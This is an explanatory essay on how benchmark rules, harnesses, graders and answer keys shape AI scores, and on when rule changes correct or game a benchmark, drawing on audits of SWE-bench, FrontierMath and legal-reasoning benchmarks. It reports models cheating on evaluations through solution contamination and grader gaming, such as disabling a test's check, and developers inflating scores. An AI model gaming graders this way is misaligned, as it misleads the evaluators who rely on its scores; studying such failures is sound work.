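# When Changing a Benchmark's Rules Corrects It and When It Games It

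## What a benchmark score depends on and what counts as gaming

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with instructions and a scoring rule, that people use to compare AI models. In April 2026, a commenter on the discussion site Hacker News who says they work at OpenAI described models that ask useful clarifying questions in the middle of a task. The benchmark's software gives these responses zero, although no instruction forbids questions. Suppose a developer adds a line to the prompt telling the model not to ask, and the score goes up. The commenter called this a gray area, because the added line might be cheating or it might be "patching the eval to better align it with user value".

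Benchmark scores have a lot of influence in AI. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) links the decline in AI interest and funding that began in the late 1980s partly to a 1987 speech-to-text benchmark, on which the best AI systems failed to beat simple statistical methods. It links the field's revival to a 2012 result on ImageNet, an image classification benchmark. Today companies cite scores when they launch models, and buyers consult them when choosing a model. A developer whose model asks many questions could therefore gain from the added line, whether or not it is a good idea.

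### The parts of a score

A benchmark score depends on six things besides the model: the task, the instructions, the harness, the grader, the answer key and the rule that combines the results. An invented coding task shows how each one affects the score. A Python project contains a function, `average()`, that crashes on an empty list. The model receives the code and a one-line bug report asking for a fix. A hidden test then checks whether the function returns 0 for an empty list. Every variation that follows uses the same model.

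A benchmark score depends partly on how the task is worded. The bug report does not specify what the function should return. Zero is a reasonable answer, but so is `None`, Python's value for "nothing here", and a careful programmer might ask which is wanted. If the report included the words "return 0", the model would pass almost every time. A task that omits information needed to determine the right result is underspecified. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide published by the AI developer Anthropic in January 2026, gives a real case from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of technical jobs on a computer's command line. An audit showed that a task could ask for a script without naming a file path while the tests assumed a particular one, so an agent (a model that works through tools over many steps) could write a good script and still fail.

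The instructions tell a model how to approach the task, including what it may use and how it should submit its work. If they say "Complete the task without asking questions," a model that would have asked has to guess, and some of its guesses will be right. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models for the government. (It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.) CAISI found that it needed to fix its instructions for a benchmark that asks models to exploit a known software vulnerability. The old prompt restricted models to the material provided, so a model that obeyed had less to work with than one that ignored the rule. The new prompt lets models download and inspect the target's source code, because human researchers would often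 do the same. NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI, published both wordings.

The harness, also called a scaffold, is the software that runs the model on the tasks and controls what it can see, remember and do. One harness might treat any message without a code edit as the end of the attempt, so a model that asks a question fails with the bug unfixed. Another might pass the question to a simulated user, who answers "zero". A third might answer no questions but show the model the whole file. The model then sees that a neighbouring function, `median()`, already returns 0 for an empty list, copies that convention and passes.

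These effects are large in practice. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scores 45.9% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro under a standardized harness and 55.4% under Anthropic's own harness, Claude Code. By comparison, papers commonly present gains of 2 to 4 points as meaningful advances in models. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, compared two configurations of one harness on 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from Python projects. The model completely solved 43 tasks with the configuration that kept the full conversation, and 72 with the one that shortened old tool results as the model's memory filled up and stepped in when work stalled. Lewis deliberately used a tight memory limit, so the gain may be smaller with a looser one.

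*What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) found that no harness led consistently and that the direction of the effect changed with the model, so a reader can't simply adjust scores for the harness. It also cites a study in which a single harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one, so some apparent harness effects come from the quality of the adapter. A higher score doesn't always reflect more computation. In a Terminal-Bench 2.0 comparison that *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) discusses, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 52.1% in one harness and 57.8% in another, but used about 65 times as many input tokens (the units of text a model reads) in the lower-scoring harness. Memory settings can also affect scores. Anthropic describes how a strict limit can end a run because of a brief spike in memory use when the attempt would otherwise have succeeded.

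The grader decides whether a response passes, and the answer key records the right answer. Coding benchmarks often put both in the same test file, which makes them easy to confuse. Suppose the answer in the key is 0 and the model's function returns 0.0. A grader that compares printed text rejects this response, while a grader that compares numbers accepts it. If the answer in the key were `None`, both graders would reject the response, and changing how they compare answers wouldn't help. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that one of its models had not solved consistently, and found that 35.5% had overly strict tests that required specific implementation details, so many working solutions failed.

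Finally, a score depends on the rule for combining results, and different rules can give different but accurate scores for the same model. Suppose the model fixes `average()` in three attempts out of four, so its average success rate is 75%. If the benchmark allows three independent attempts and counts any success (pass@3), the expected score is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. If it requires all three attempts to succeed (pass^3), the expected score is 0.75³, or about 42%. Anthropic recommends measures like pass@3 for tools where one success is enough and measures like pass^3 for agents whose users need consistency.

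Benchmark authors usually publish their instructions, harness and grader together as a package called the reference implementation. Running it unchanged removes many of these choices, but not all. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own evaluations, points out that scores also depend on how the evaluator accesses the model, including which company's interface they use.

### False failures and false passes

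To decide which settings are right, someone has to state the target ability, which is what the benchmark is meant to measure. This can differ from what its rules reward. Researchers discuss the match between the two as construct validity. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) traces the term to psychology, which needed tests for things like personality that nobody can verify directly.

Once we know which ability a benchmark is meant to measure, we can judge whether a response is good separately from whether the grader passes it. Here that ability is repairing `average()` so that it handles empty lists and still works on all others.

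| | Grader passes it | Grader fails it |
|---|---|---|
| **Response does what the task is meant to test** | True pass: the function returns 0 for an empty list and correct averages otherwise | False failure: the function returns 0.0, and the grader compares text |
| **Response does not do it** | False pass: the function returns 0 for every list, and the test tries only the empty one | True failure: the function still crashes |

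Developers tend to complain about false failures because they can see a good response scored zero. False passes draw fewer complaints, and finding them takes a second judgement that does not rely on the grader. METR (2025), a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, read code that agents had submitted and judged whether a project could merge it without substantial extra work. It then compared those judgements with the automated test results. A developer who repairs only the false failures will raise the score but may not make it more accurate, since the false passes were already inflating it.

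Where the clarifying question belongs in the table depends on the target ability. If the target is fixing bugs from a bare report with nobody available to help, a model that stops to ask has not done the job, and zero is a true failure. But zero is a false failure if the target is being useful to a programmer who can answer, since asking may then be the best first move. A benchmark's name may not make clear which ability is meant. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared how 56 benchmarks rank models and found that accuracy on BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, gave a ranking closer to those of the reasoning benchmarks than to those of the other bias benchmarks. That is only a correlation, but it is a reason to look at what the tasks reward before relying on a benchmark's name.

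### Cheating by a model and gaming by a developer

The commenter used the word "cheating", which Hamin and Edelman defined for CAISI in November 2025. They say that evaluation cheating happens when a model exploits a gap between what a task is intended to measure and how the evaluator implemented it, "solving the task in a way that subverts the validity of the measurement". They distinguish solution contamination, in which the model obtains information that reveals the answer, from grader gaming, in which it satisfies the automated scoring without fulfilling the task's purpose. Copying the fix for `average()` from a later version of the project online would be contamination, and disabling the check that the test performs would be grader gaming. CAISI found successful cheating of these kinds in its own logs, at rates from at least 0.1% to at least 4.8% depending on the benchmark.

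The definition does not depend on what the model knew or intended, and the model need not have broken an explicit rule. NIST explains that the validity of a measurement depends on whether the solution violated the evaluator's intent. It treats a model's willingness to go against the spirit of its instructions as a separate issue that matters for real-world use. This makes the definition practical, because an evaluator can compare a transcript with the purpose of a task without working out whether the model understood that a shortcut was unwelcome. The drawback is that the definition depends on the evaluator's intent, which may be vague or unwritten. For example, an evaluator who never thought about clarifying questions had no intent regarding them.

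A model that asks what an empty list should return gets a zero, but by this definition it is not cheating, because it exploits no gap. The definition also doesn't cover the developer who adds the line to the prompt, because it concerns what models do. Gaming, as distinct from CAISI's "grader gaming", is a choice by a developer or evaluator that raises a reported score without a matching rise in the target ability. The Hacker News commenter's examples include testing a hundred versions of a model and secretly tuning prompts to avoid known failures. A developer can do either with a model that never cheats, and a developer whose model does cheat can still behave well by catching those runs and refusing to count them.

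A correction is a rule change that makes scores reflect the target ability more accurately, whichever models gain or lose by it. Corrections can be hard to tell apart from gaming because both can raise a score without changing the model, for example by editing a prompt or a grader. If the old rule understated the ability, the higher score is more accurate. Otherwise, it is inflated. The proposer's motives don't determine which is the case, though a financial interest is a good reason to check the evidence more carefully.

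A single revision can both correct a benchmark and game it. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark on reproducing research results. According to Anthropic, one of its researchers then found that the grader penalized "96.12" when the answer key had "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved randomness that made exact reproduction impossible. After repairs, and with a less constrained harness, the model scored 95%. Accepting 96.12 looks like a correction if the benchmark is meant to test reproducing results rather than decimal precision. The less constrained harness is a different kind of change and needs its own justification. Anthropic reports only the combined result, so readers cannot tell how much of the 53-point rise came from the repairs and how much from the harness.

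Epoch AI compared the scores that developers reported on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, with scores from its own standardized runs, and found that most agreed closely. This is evidence that developers do not routinely exaggerate their scores. It is weaker evidence for agent benchmarks, because the harness does much less in a question-and-answer test.

### Why fidelity and meaning can conflict

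Following the published rules and measuring what matters are both sensible principles, but they conflict in the commenter's case. The first protects comparison between models, and the second protects the meaning of the score. CAISI's draft guidance on benchmark evaluations, which NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* opened for comment in January 2026, covers both concerns. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark* (Smith, 2026) lists comparability across models and validity for real-world use as separate principles.

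Suppose that under the published rules, model A solves 65 of 100 tasks and asks a question on ten others, which all count as failures. Model B never asks and solves 70. A's developer then adds the line forbidding questions, and A attempts the ten tasks and solves eight, raising its score to 73. If the developer reports that 73 next to B's old 70, A ranks above B because of a prompt that only A received. Yet the old ranking was also questionable, since A failed ten tasks by asking questions, a habit many users would appreciate. Running B with the new line would make the two scores comparable, but A's new score still wouldn't be comparable with those of older models on the leaderboard, some of which may no longer be available to run.

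The main reason to follow a benchmark's published rules, even when they are flawed, is that every model is then scored on the same test. If each developer could replace the rules with whatever it thinks matters, each would first notice the faults that hurt its own model, and their scores would soon come from different tests.

But a shared rule gives a fair comparison only if its flaws affect all models about equally, and often they do not. Anthropic describes tasks in a METR benchmark where agents were told to reach a stated score, but the grader required them to exceed it. This put models that followed the instructions at a disadvantage to models that ignored the stated goal. Keeping such a rule for comparability would mean comparing models on the wrong thing. Published rules can also leave important settings open. CAISI was running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators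 ran it without. NIST says the center had found no clear preferred setting in the benchmark's documentation, so it learned of the difference from other evaluators' transcripts.

The same NIST guidance can support either side of the commenter's question. It advises evaluators to put in the prompt "all and only the rules" they intend to enforce. If the grader will give questions a zero, this advice requires saying so in advance, and the added line looks like a patch. But the guidance also warns that overly restrictive rules can take away legitimate strategies and so hide what a model would achieve in a realistic setting. Asking a programmer what a function should return for an empty list is clearly a legitimate strategy. On that reading, the line removes a useful behaviour to suit a faulty grader, and a better repair might let someone answer the question or give credit for asking it. The advice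 is meant for evaluators who give every model the same prompt, and the commenter did not say whether the other models would also get the new line.

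## Showing that the rule is wrong and choosing the repair

Before anyone changes a rule, someone has to show that it is wrong. A low score can't show that by itself, because weak models also score low on a sound benchmark. The usual method is an audit, in which reviewers compare each task's instructions with its grader and answer key, and decide whether each response deserved its pass or fail. Their findings also narrow the choice of repair, since evaluators can fix some faults by regrading old responses but need new runs to fix others.

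### How an audit works

In July 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark it had recommended to other developers in February. Each task is based on a past change to a real software project, for which the project's developers also wrote tests. The model receives a description of the change and the code as it stood beforehand. The harness then runs tests that the model has never seen. The best models' pass rate on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

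OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how an automatic filter checked each task's instructions, its tests and models' attempts at it, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then had those tasks reviewed in two separate ways.

In the agent-assisted review, AI agents built on Codex, OpenAI's coding system, could open files and run tests in each project's code. This access matters because a vague prompt can still be fair if the code supplies the missing detail. In the invented `average()` task, the neighbouring function `median()` showed what to return for an empty list, so a reviewer who read only the bug report would have wrongly called the task broken. After the agents made several independent passes, a researcher read their summaries and made the final judgement. The review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark.

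Five experienced software engineers reviewed each flagged task. They judged it from the problem statement, the tests and the project's original fix before reading the filter's analysis, which made them less likely to simply agree with it. They passed disagreements on for further investigation. The engineers found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%, and their judgements overlapped with the agents' defect categories in 74% of cases. OpenAI estimated the overall share of broken tasks at about 30% and withdrew its recommendation.

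Only the 286 flagged tasks got this closer review, so the audit doesn't show how many broken tasks the filter missed among the other 445. Reviewers could have estimated that number by checking a random sample. If they had found three broken tasks in a sample of 50, for instance, they would have estimated about 27 among the 445.

OpenAI also had something to gain from finding flaws in SWE-bench Pro. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Codex, running OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had scored 31 points on the benchmark in an index by the analytics firm Artificial Analysis, against 64 to 84 on other tests. The 731 tasks are public, so outsiders can check OpenAI's findings.

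### Four kinds of defect

OpenAI sorted the faults into four types, which do not all push scores in the same direction.

| Defect | What goes wrong | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|
| **Overly strict tests** | The tests enforce an implementation detail that the prompt does not mention | False failure |
| **Underspecified prompt** | The prompt omits a requirement that the hidden tests enforce and that a model could not reasonably infer | False failure |
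| **Misleading prompt** | The prompt points to the wrong behaviour or contradicts the tests | False failure for a model that follows the prompt |
| **Low-coverage tests** | The tests check too little of the requested feature | False pass |

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the report of its earlier audit, gives an example of an overly strict test. A task from the Python project pylint is to build a diagram tool that can read type hints, which are notes in the code that state what kind of value a variable holds. The test file imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the prompt. A working solution that uses another name crashes the test file before any test runs.

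One task from SymPy, a mathematics library, has an underspecified prompt. The developers' original change fixed three problems with one function, and their tests cover all three, but the task description mentions only one. Models often fix that one and fail the tests for the other two.

The Decoder describes a misleading prompt from the OpenLibrary project, in which the task description calls for one space but the hidden test expects two. A model that follows the instructions fails, and one that ignores them might pass. If following instructions is part of the ability being tested, this fault can produce false passes as well as false failures.

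Broken tasks lower some models' scores more than others. The tests for one task from the web framework Django require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem statement doesn't explicitly ask for. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved it because it recalled in its reasoning that Django had added `edit_only` around version 4.1. This was one of 31 tasks that GPT-5.2 solved although OpenAI had judged them almost impossible. A strict test can therefore measure memory, which favours models trained on the project's later code.

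Something similar must be happening on SWE-bench Pro, although we can't tell from the figures how much of it is memory. A model that passes 80.3% of 731 tasks fails about 144. The engineers judged 249 tasks broken, so the model passed at least 105 of those. It may have remembered the original fix, guessed a hidden requirement or benefited from tests that checked too little. An auditor has to find out which of these happened to get an accurate score.

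### Why auditing only failures inflates scores

The SWE-bench Verified audit covered 138 problems that OpenAI's model o3 had failed in at least some of 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every issue they raised. The reviewers found material faults in 59.4% of the problems, mostly overly strict tests and underspecified prompts. These problems had already been through a clean-up in 2024, when three experts reviewed each of 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench and OpenAI kept the best 500.

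The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems audited. It comes to 82 faulty problems, which is 16.4% of the 500 in the benchmark, and the audit did not cover the other 362. The figure supports the claim that many of the remaining failures were caused by flaws in the benchmark and not by the models. It can't be used to calculate a corrected score, because nobody checked whether the passes were genuine.

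In an invented example, a model passes 60 of 100 tasks and fails 40, but 10 of the passes and 10 of the failures are false. The model actually did what 60 of the tasks were meant to test, counting the 50 genuine passes and the 10 false failures.

| Invented example | Passes counted | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| **Published rules** | 50 genuine, 10 false | 60 |
| **Repair false failures only** | 60 genuine, 10 false | 70 |
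| **Repair both kinds** | 60 genuine | 60 |

The original score was right by luck, because the two kinds of error cancelled out. Repairing only the failures makes the score less accurate, even though each repair is justified, and it can never lower the score. A developer who reviews only its own model's failures can judge each task honestly and still end up with an inflated total.

If *P* is the number of passes, *F* the number of failures, *a* the share of passes that are false and *b* the share of failures that are false, the corrected number of passes is *P*(1 − *a*) + *Fb*. In the example, *a* is one sixth and *b* is one quarter, which gives 50 + 10 = 60. An auditor who can't review every result can estimate *a* and *b* from random samples of the passes and the failures.

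False passes matter more as models improve. If the shares stay the same but the model now passes 90 of the 100 tasks, the corrected score is 77.5, made up of 75 valid passes and 2.5 wrongly failed tasks. Auditing only the failures would raise the score from 90 to 92.5. On a benchmark where the leading models score above 80%, most of the possible error is therefore among the passes.

Choosing tasks by one model's failures also biases comparisons between models. Suppose a SWE-bench Verified task has an overly strict test that o3 happened to pass every time but a rival's model failed. The task would never have entered OpenAI's sample, and the rival's false failure would have stayed. The bias did little damage in this case because OpenAI used the audit to argue for dropping the benchmark, not to publish new rankings. It would do more damage in an audit used to correct the scores.

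The SWE-bench Pro audit was less one-sided, since its filter was meant to catch broken tasks of any kind and its categories included low-coverage tests. But the engineers chose low coverage as the most common fault for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agents did so for only 4.1%, possibly because a false pass leaves no error message to investigate. An audit that relies mainly on AI agents may miss many of the faults that help models.

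### What a better review can find

The number of errors found in a benchmark can depend heavily on the review. Epoch AI had expert mathematicians check every problem before adding it to FrontierMath, its benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. A second review of a random subsample found errors in about 1 problem in 20.

A new review in 2026 found far more errors. On 11 May, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that it would publish corrected scores once people had checked the flags thoroughly. The corrected set came out on 12 June and, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI corrected 123 problems and removed 5 in Tiers 1–3, the larger and easier part, and corrected 12 and removed 7 in Tier 4, the hardest part.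 This left 338 of the original 350 problems.

Random sampling keeps auditors from choosing convenient tasks, but reviewers can still miss errors, especially in problems that take a specialist hours or days to solve. OpenAI says of SWE-bench Pro that better models can now inspect prompts, tests and edge cases at a depth that used to cost too much. An old error rate may therefore depend as much on how well the reviewers could find errors as on how many the benchmark contains.

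Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that every model's score rose after the correction, while the ranking of models stayed similar. The rise doesn't show that the audit was one-sided, because most FrontierMath answers are single numbers or formulas. If the key has a wrong answer, a model that solves the problem will be marked wrong, and a model that doesn't solve it is unlikely to match the key by chance. Nearly all the grading errors from such a key will be false failures, so even an audit that checks passes as carefully as failures should raise scores. This reasoning doesn't apply to coding tests, where an incomplete program can easily pass a weak test.

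Epoch AI discloses that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. This would have deserved a closer look if the correction had moved OpenAI's models up relative to the others. The ranking stayed similar, which makes the relationship less concerning, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led the corrected set at its release, with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4.

### What evidence a finding needs

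The error rates measure how bad a benchmark is overall, but a repair has to fix particular faults. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (Xiao and Cai, 2026) sets out what evidence should accompany each reported fault. Xiao and Cai audited nine benchmarks in which a model applies written rules to a case, such as calculating a tax bill from a form's instructions.

Their standard requires four things for each finding. The first is the name of the faulty component, such as the answer key or the grader, and its exact version. The second is a complete witness, meaning a case, source passage or run record in which anyone can see the fault. The third is either a control, which is a comparison that rules out other explanations, or a trace of the error to its source. The fourth is an explanation of how the fault affects scoring.

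One of their cases comes from TheAgentCompany, a benchmark of office work. Three departments have an equipment budget of $10,000 each, and the agent has to tell each manager what the requested equipment costs and whether the budget covers it. Xiao and Cai suspected that the grader checked only the costs. They wrote replies by hand, put them in the chats that the grader reads, and ran the official scoring software:

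- replies with the expected costs and correct budget judgements scored 4 points out of 4;
- replies with the expected costs but no budget judgements also scored 4;
- replies with the expected costs and every budget judgement reversed scored 4 again;
- replies with correct budget judgements and one cost changed from $11,917 to $11,918 scored 2.

The reversed replies show that the grader accepts wrong answers, since in them one manager is told that $11,917 fits into $10,000. Without the changed cost as a control, a sceptic could say that a set-up mistake had made the grader accept everything. The rule therefore gives a false pass to an agent that omits half the job. No model wrote the replies, so the check doesn't measure how often real agents benefit. Writing a clearly wrong answer and seeing whether the grader accepts it is still an easy way to look for false passes.

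Agreement among a benchmark's own parts is much weaker evidence. DeonticBench, a benchmark on applying legal rules, comes with programs that compute its reference answers. Xiao and Cai ran 618 of them, and the official scoring rule accepted every output. Yet they found discrepancies in 20 of the programs. In one, a taxpayer named Alice should get two exemptions of $2,000, one for herself and one for her father Bob. The program counts Bob twice and leaves Alice out, which also comes to $4,000. Rerunning a program can show that it gives the same answer again, but someone has to compare the program with the law to find out whether that answer follows from it.

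Xiao and Cai's review has limits. AI models helped interpret the rules, no lawyers or tax experts took part, and the reviewers of proposed repairs could see the findings they were meant to judge. These limits matter little for faults that anyone can reproduce with a calculator, but more for findings that depend on interpreting a legal text.

### Corrections that permit rescoring

Xiao and Cai group repairs by what an evaluator has to do afterwards. In the simplest class, only the answer key or the grader changes, while the rules, the question and the facts given to the model stay the same. The stored responses still answer the same question, so the evaluator can grade them under both versions. Because the responses are identical, any difference in the score comes from the correction.

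The clearest example is a misplaced decimal point. LegalBench is a collection of legal reasoning tasks, and its SARA numeric task asks how much tax a person owes. For one case the answer in the key is $259,487, and a model answered $259,487.13. The prompt does not forbid cents. The grader treats the response as follows:

1. It deletes commas and decimal points, which turns 259,487.13 into 25948713.
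2. It divides this by the reference plus 0.1, so 25,948,713 ÷ 259,487.1, or about 100.
3. It subtracts 1, which leaves about 99.
4. It accepts the answer only if the result is within 0.1 of zero, a tolerance of roughly 10%. It therefore rejects an answer that is 13 cents off.

If the grader keeps the decimal point, it divides 259,487.13 by 259,487.1. The result is almost exactly 1, and the difference is within the tolerance, so the answer passes. This repair doesn't change the tolerance, the key or the response.

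The same fault also produces false passes. An answer of $2,594.87 is a hundredth of the right amount, but without its decimal point it becomes 259487, which the grader accepts. A developer who checks only its own model's failures would find the wrongly rejected answers but could easily miss these false passes.

The formula has a second fault. When the right answer is zero, the grader divides the response by 0.1, so only a number between 0.09 and 0.11 can pass. Deleting decimal points leaves only whole numbers, so no response passes. Four of the 96 test cases have zero as the answer, so a file that copies the answer key exactly scores 92 out of 96. Keeping the decimal point doesn't solve this, because the grader would still reject "0" and would now accept "0.10". Xiao and Cai therefore added a separate rule that when the right answer is zero, the response must be exactly zero.

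They tested the corrections on stored responses from Anthropic's Haiku 5.5, OpenAI's GPT6 Luna and Google's Gemma 4 31B. The table also includes two other benchmarks from the same audit.

| Model | LegalBench SARA, accepted of 96 | RuleArena Tax, accepted of 300 | ConditionalQA, average exact-match score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Haiku 5.5** | 8 → 91 | 209 → 224 | 58.63% → 58.63% |
| **GPT6 Luna** | 9 → 87 | 241 → 261 | 52.34% → 47.93% |
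| **Gemma 4 31B** | 8 → 88 | 195 → 220 | 58.02% → 47.23% |

The main result on LegalBench SARA is the rise in scores from about 9% to above 90%. Most of the gain comes from preserving decimals, so the old score mostly measured whether a model wrote cents. The zero rule adds four cases per model, and no response that had passed now fails. Luna came first under the old grader, with the other two models tied, and comes last under the new one. But each model answered each case only once, and the corrected scores lie within four cases of one another, so the new order is not a reliable ranking.

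In RuleArena Tax, the fault was in the answer key. A line on the tax form requires people to subtract one amount from another and enter zero if the result is negative. The program that generated the key kept the negative result instead. In one case it carried forward −$1,090 where the form requires 0. Other taxes minus payments came to $703, so the key recorded a refund of $387 when the taxpayer owed $703. Replacing negative results with zero on that line changed 27 of the 300 answers.

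Xiao and Cai identified the 27 cases by rerunning the program before they collected any model's responses, so they could not have picked the cases to help a particular model. The number of cases also limited the effect in advance, because changing 27 answers out of 300 can move a score by at most nine percentage points. The order of the models stayed the same, although Haiku's lead over Gemma shrank from 14 cases to 4.

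Haiku also lost one case. Its response had reached the old, wrong answer through a different calculation, so it no longer matched the corrected key. A sound correction can take points away from a model, and an evaluator who rescored only the failures would have missed this case. A response can also match the new key despite an error in its work. In another case, Gemma added up five credits and got $8,841 instead of $7,841, but the final answer was unaffected because either total was large enough to make the result zero.

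ConditionalQA needed a correction that could only lower scores. The benchmark consists of questions about policy documents, and its grader averages only over the questions for which it finds a response. Xiao and Cai tested the grader with a file that copied all 285 reference answers, which scored 100%. The file still scored 100% when they deleted one answer, but its score fell to 284 out of 285 when they replaced that answer with a wrong one. A model could therefore score higher by giving no usable answer than by giving a wrong one.

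Haiku submitted a valid answer to every question, while Luna had 24 missing and Gemma 53. Counting the missing answers as zero lowers Luna's and Gemma's scores but doesn't change Haiku's. Gemma had been almost level with Haiku and is now behind Luna.

This correction is less clear-cut than the one for decimals. The answers were missing because the models' output did not fit a data format that Xiao and Cai chose, so the zeros partly measure formatting. Xiao and Cai acknowledge that they could have rejected incomplete files instead. They also rescored eight complete files from an earlier study and found no change, which shows that the new rule affects only submissions with gaps.

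### Changes that need new responses

A repair that changes what the model sees creates an amended task, and the evaluator has to run the models again because the old responses answer a different question. Another LegalBench task shows why such a repair can be necessary. The model is asked whether Alice, who has a taxable income of $97,407, owes $24,056 under a particular section of US tax law. The answer key has "yes", which is correct under the full statute, since $17,544 plus 31% of her income above $76,400 comes to $24,056.17. But the excerpt in the prompt stops just before the tax rates, so a model can get the answer right only if it remembers the rates or guesses.

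An evaluator could restore the missing rates, but regrading the existing answers could not show what the models would have answered if they had seen those rates. A model that guessed "no" might have got it right with the full text, and one that said "yes" might also have been guessing.

Xiao and Cai measured how much the input can matter in an experiment based on OpenExempt, a benchmark on US bankruptcy law. The law has exemptions that let people in debt protect some of their property from creditors, up to certain limits. Some OpenExempt tasks give the model intermediate steps that are already solved, and some of the amounts in those steps are too low because a program applied an exemption once where a married couple could claim it twice. In one case, a couple owns a car worth $54,990. The supplied step protected only $4,450 of its value, but the couple could protect $8,900. Another allowance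 covers $30,850. Haiku used the supplied amount and concluded that $19,690 would stay unprotected, when the right figure was $15,240.

Haiku gave acceptable answers to 50 of 69 cases with the original amounts, 68 with corrected amounts, and 69 with no intermediate amounts. The other two models changed much less. With the corrected amounts, Luna went from 66 to 68 and Gemma from 65 to 64. Nobody could have worked out these differences from the old responses. The experiment shows how bad inputs can affect answers, but it doesn't give a corrected score for OpenExempt because it needed extra assumptions, such as each spouse owning half of everything. With one response per case, a change of one or two cases means little.

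Adding a goal to an ambiguous question also creates an amended task. In RuleArena Airline, models must calculate the total cost of a trip, including baggage fees, but the task doesn't specify which bags get a passenger's free allowances. In one case, two allocations lead to totals of $1,019 and $949, and the answer key uses $949. Telling the model to minimize the cost would remove the ambiguity, but the benchmark would then test whether models can find the cheapest allocation, which the original question did not require. The evaluator could instead accept any total that the written rules allow, which would avoid the new runs but make the test easier.

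Maintainers can also make a rule and an answer key agree by rewriting the rule. In SOP-Bench, a benchmark on following business procedures, a user reported nine cases of referral abuse in which the stored answer contradicted the written policy, and two in which the policy led to a tie. Under that policy, the category with the most points determined what to do with an account. One account had four points for "no violation" and three for a misleading advertisement, so the policy required no action, but the stored answer was to close the account. The maintainers kept their answers and changed the policy so that categories requiring closure take priority, which they called a clarification. All 200 stored answers now match the policy, but grading old responses against it would penalize a model for correctly applying the text it was given.

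The changelog on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* page records two faulty problems in January 2026 that needed different repairs. One had a faulty grader, so Epoch AI regraded the stored answers and found that five model configurations had solved the problem. The other had an error in the problem statement, so Epoch AI corrected it and reran the problem, but only for models that had scored over 10% on Tier 4. Two of those models solved it.

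The cut-off saved money and probably changed little, since one of the 48 problems in the private set is worth about two percentage points and a model scoring below 10% was unlikely to solve it. But Epoch AI reran only the stronger models, so the weaker models' scores still include a result from a faulty question. An evaluator who uses such a cut-off should at least state it, as Epoch AI did.

### Findings that stay unresolved

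Sometimes an auditor can show that an answer in the key is unjustified without being able to say what the right answer is. In one ConditionalQA question, a company announces 25 redundancies without holding a full consultation with its staff. The question is whether skipping the full consultation is acceptable, and the key says yes, with no conditions. The government guidance in the prompt advises employers always to consult, but the company may have held a partial consultation, and the case does not establish whether that would be enough. Changing the answer to "no" would therefore also be unsupported. Xiao and Cai left the question unresolved.

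They also kept a record of false alarms. In one, a reviewer proposed changing an answer from yes to no because a court had to appoint the person. The need for an appointment doesn't prevent the court from making one, so they rejected the change. Publishing rejected complaints makes an audit more credible because it shows that the reviewers did not accept every objection that would have raised a score.

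Contradictory labels raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. PolicyGuardBench asks whether a web agent's actions violated a policy. In one version of its test set, 143 of the 11,545 records belong to groups in which the model sees the same text but the answer key has different labels. A model that always gives the same answer to the same text must get at least 61 of these records wrong. This holds whichever labels are right, but it doesn't show that 61 labels are wrong, because the records may be summaries that left out details that distinguished the cases.

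An evaluator may prefer to drop such records, but the score then covers a different set of tasks. Xiao and Cai require anyone who drops records to report both the original denominator and the reduced one, which for PolicyGuardBench would be 11,545 and 11,402.

Suppose a hypothetical model was credited with solving 20 of the 50 original Tier 4 problems in FrontierMath, or 40%. If none of those 20 were among the seven problems that Epoch AI removed, its score on the remaining 43 rises to 46.5%, although it has solved no additional problems. If five of them were, it keeps 15 of 43 and its score falls to 34.9%. A reader who sees only "46.5%" cannot tell whether the model improved or the problem set changed.

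Reporting a score as "20 of 43, from an original 50" lets the reader work out how much the removal could matter. The model could have solved anywhere from none to all of sound versions of the seven missing problems, so its score on all 50 would have been between 40% and 54%. If another model's score lies inside that range, the removal may have determined which of the two scored higher.

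## Clarifying questions scored as failures

If a model notices that a task is missing a detail and asks about it, dropping the task is a drastic fix. The evaluator could instead answer the question, add the detail to the task, give credit for asking, or forbid questions (the option that troubled the commenter on Hacker News). These choices give the same models different scores and can change which model ranks first.

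### How a question becomes a zero

On a one-turn benchmark, the model's first reply is its final submission, so if the model asks a question, the grader has no code to test. Agent benchmarks allow many steps, but many have no one to answer questions. Asking one then either ends the attempt or leaves the model waiting until time runs out, and the grader checks unfinished work.

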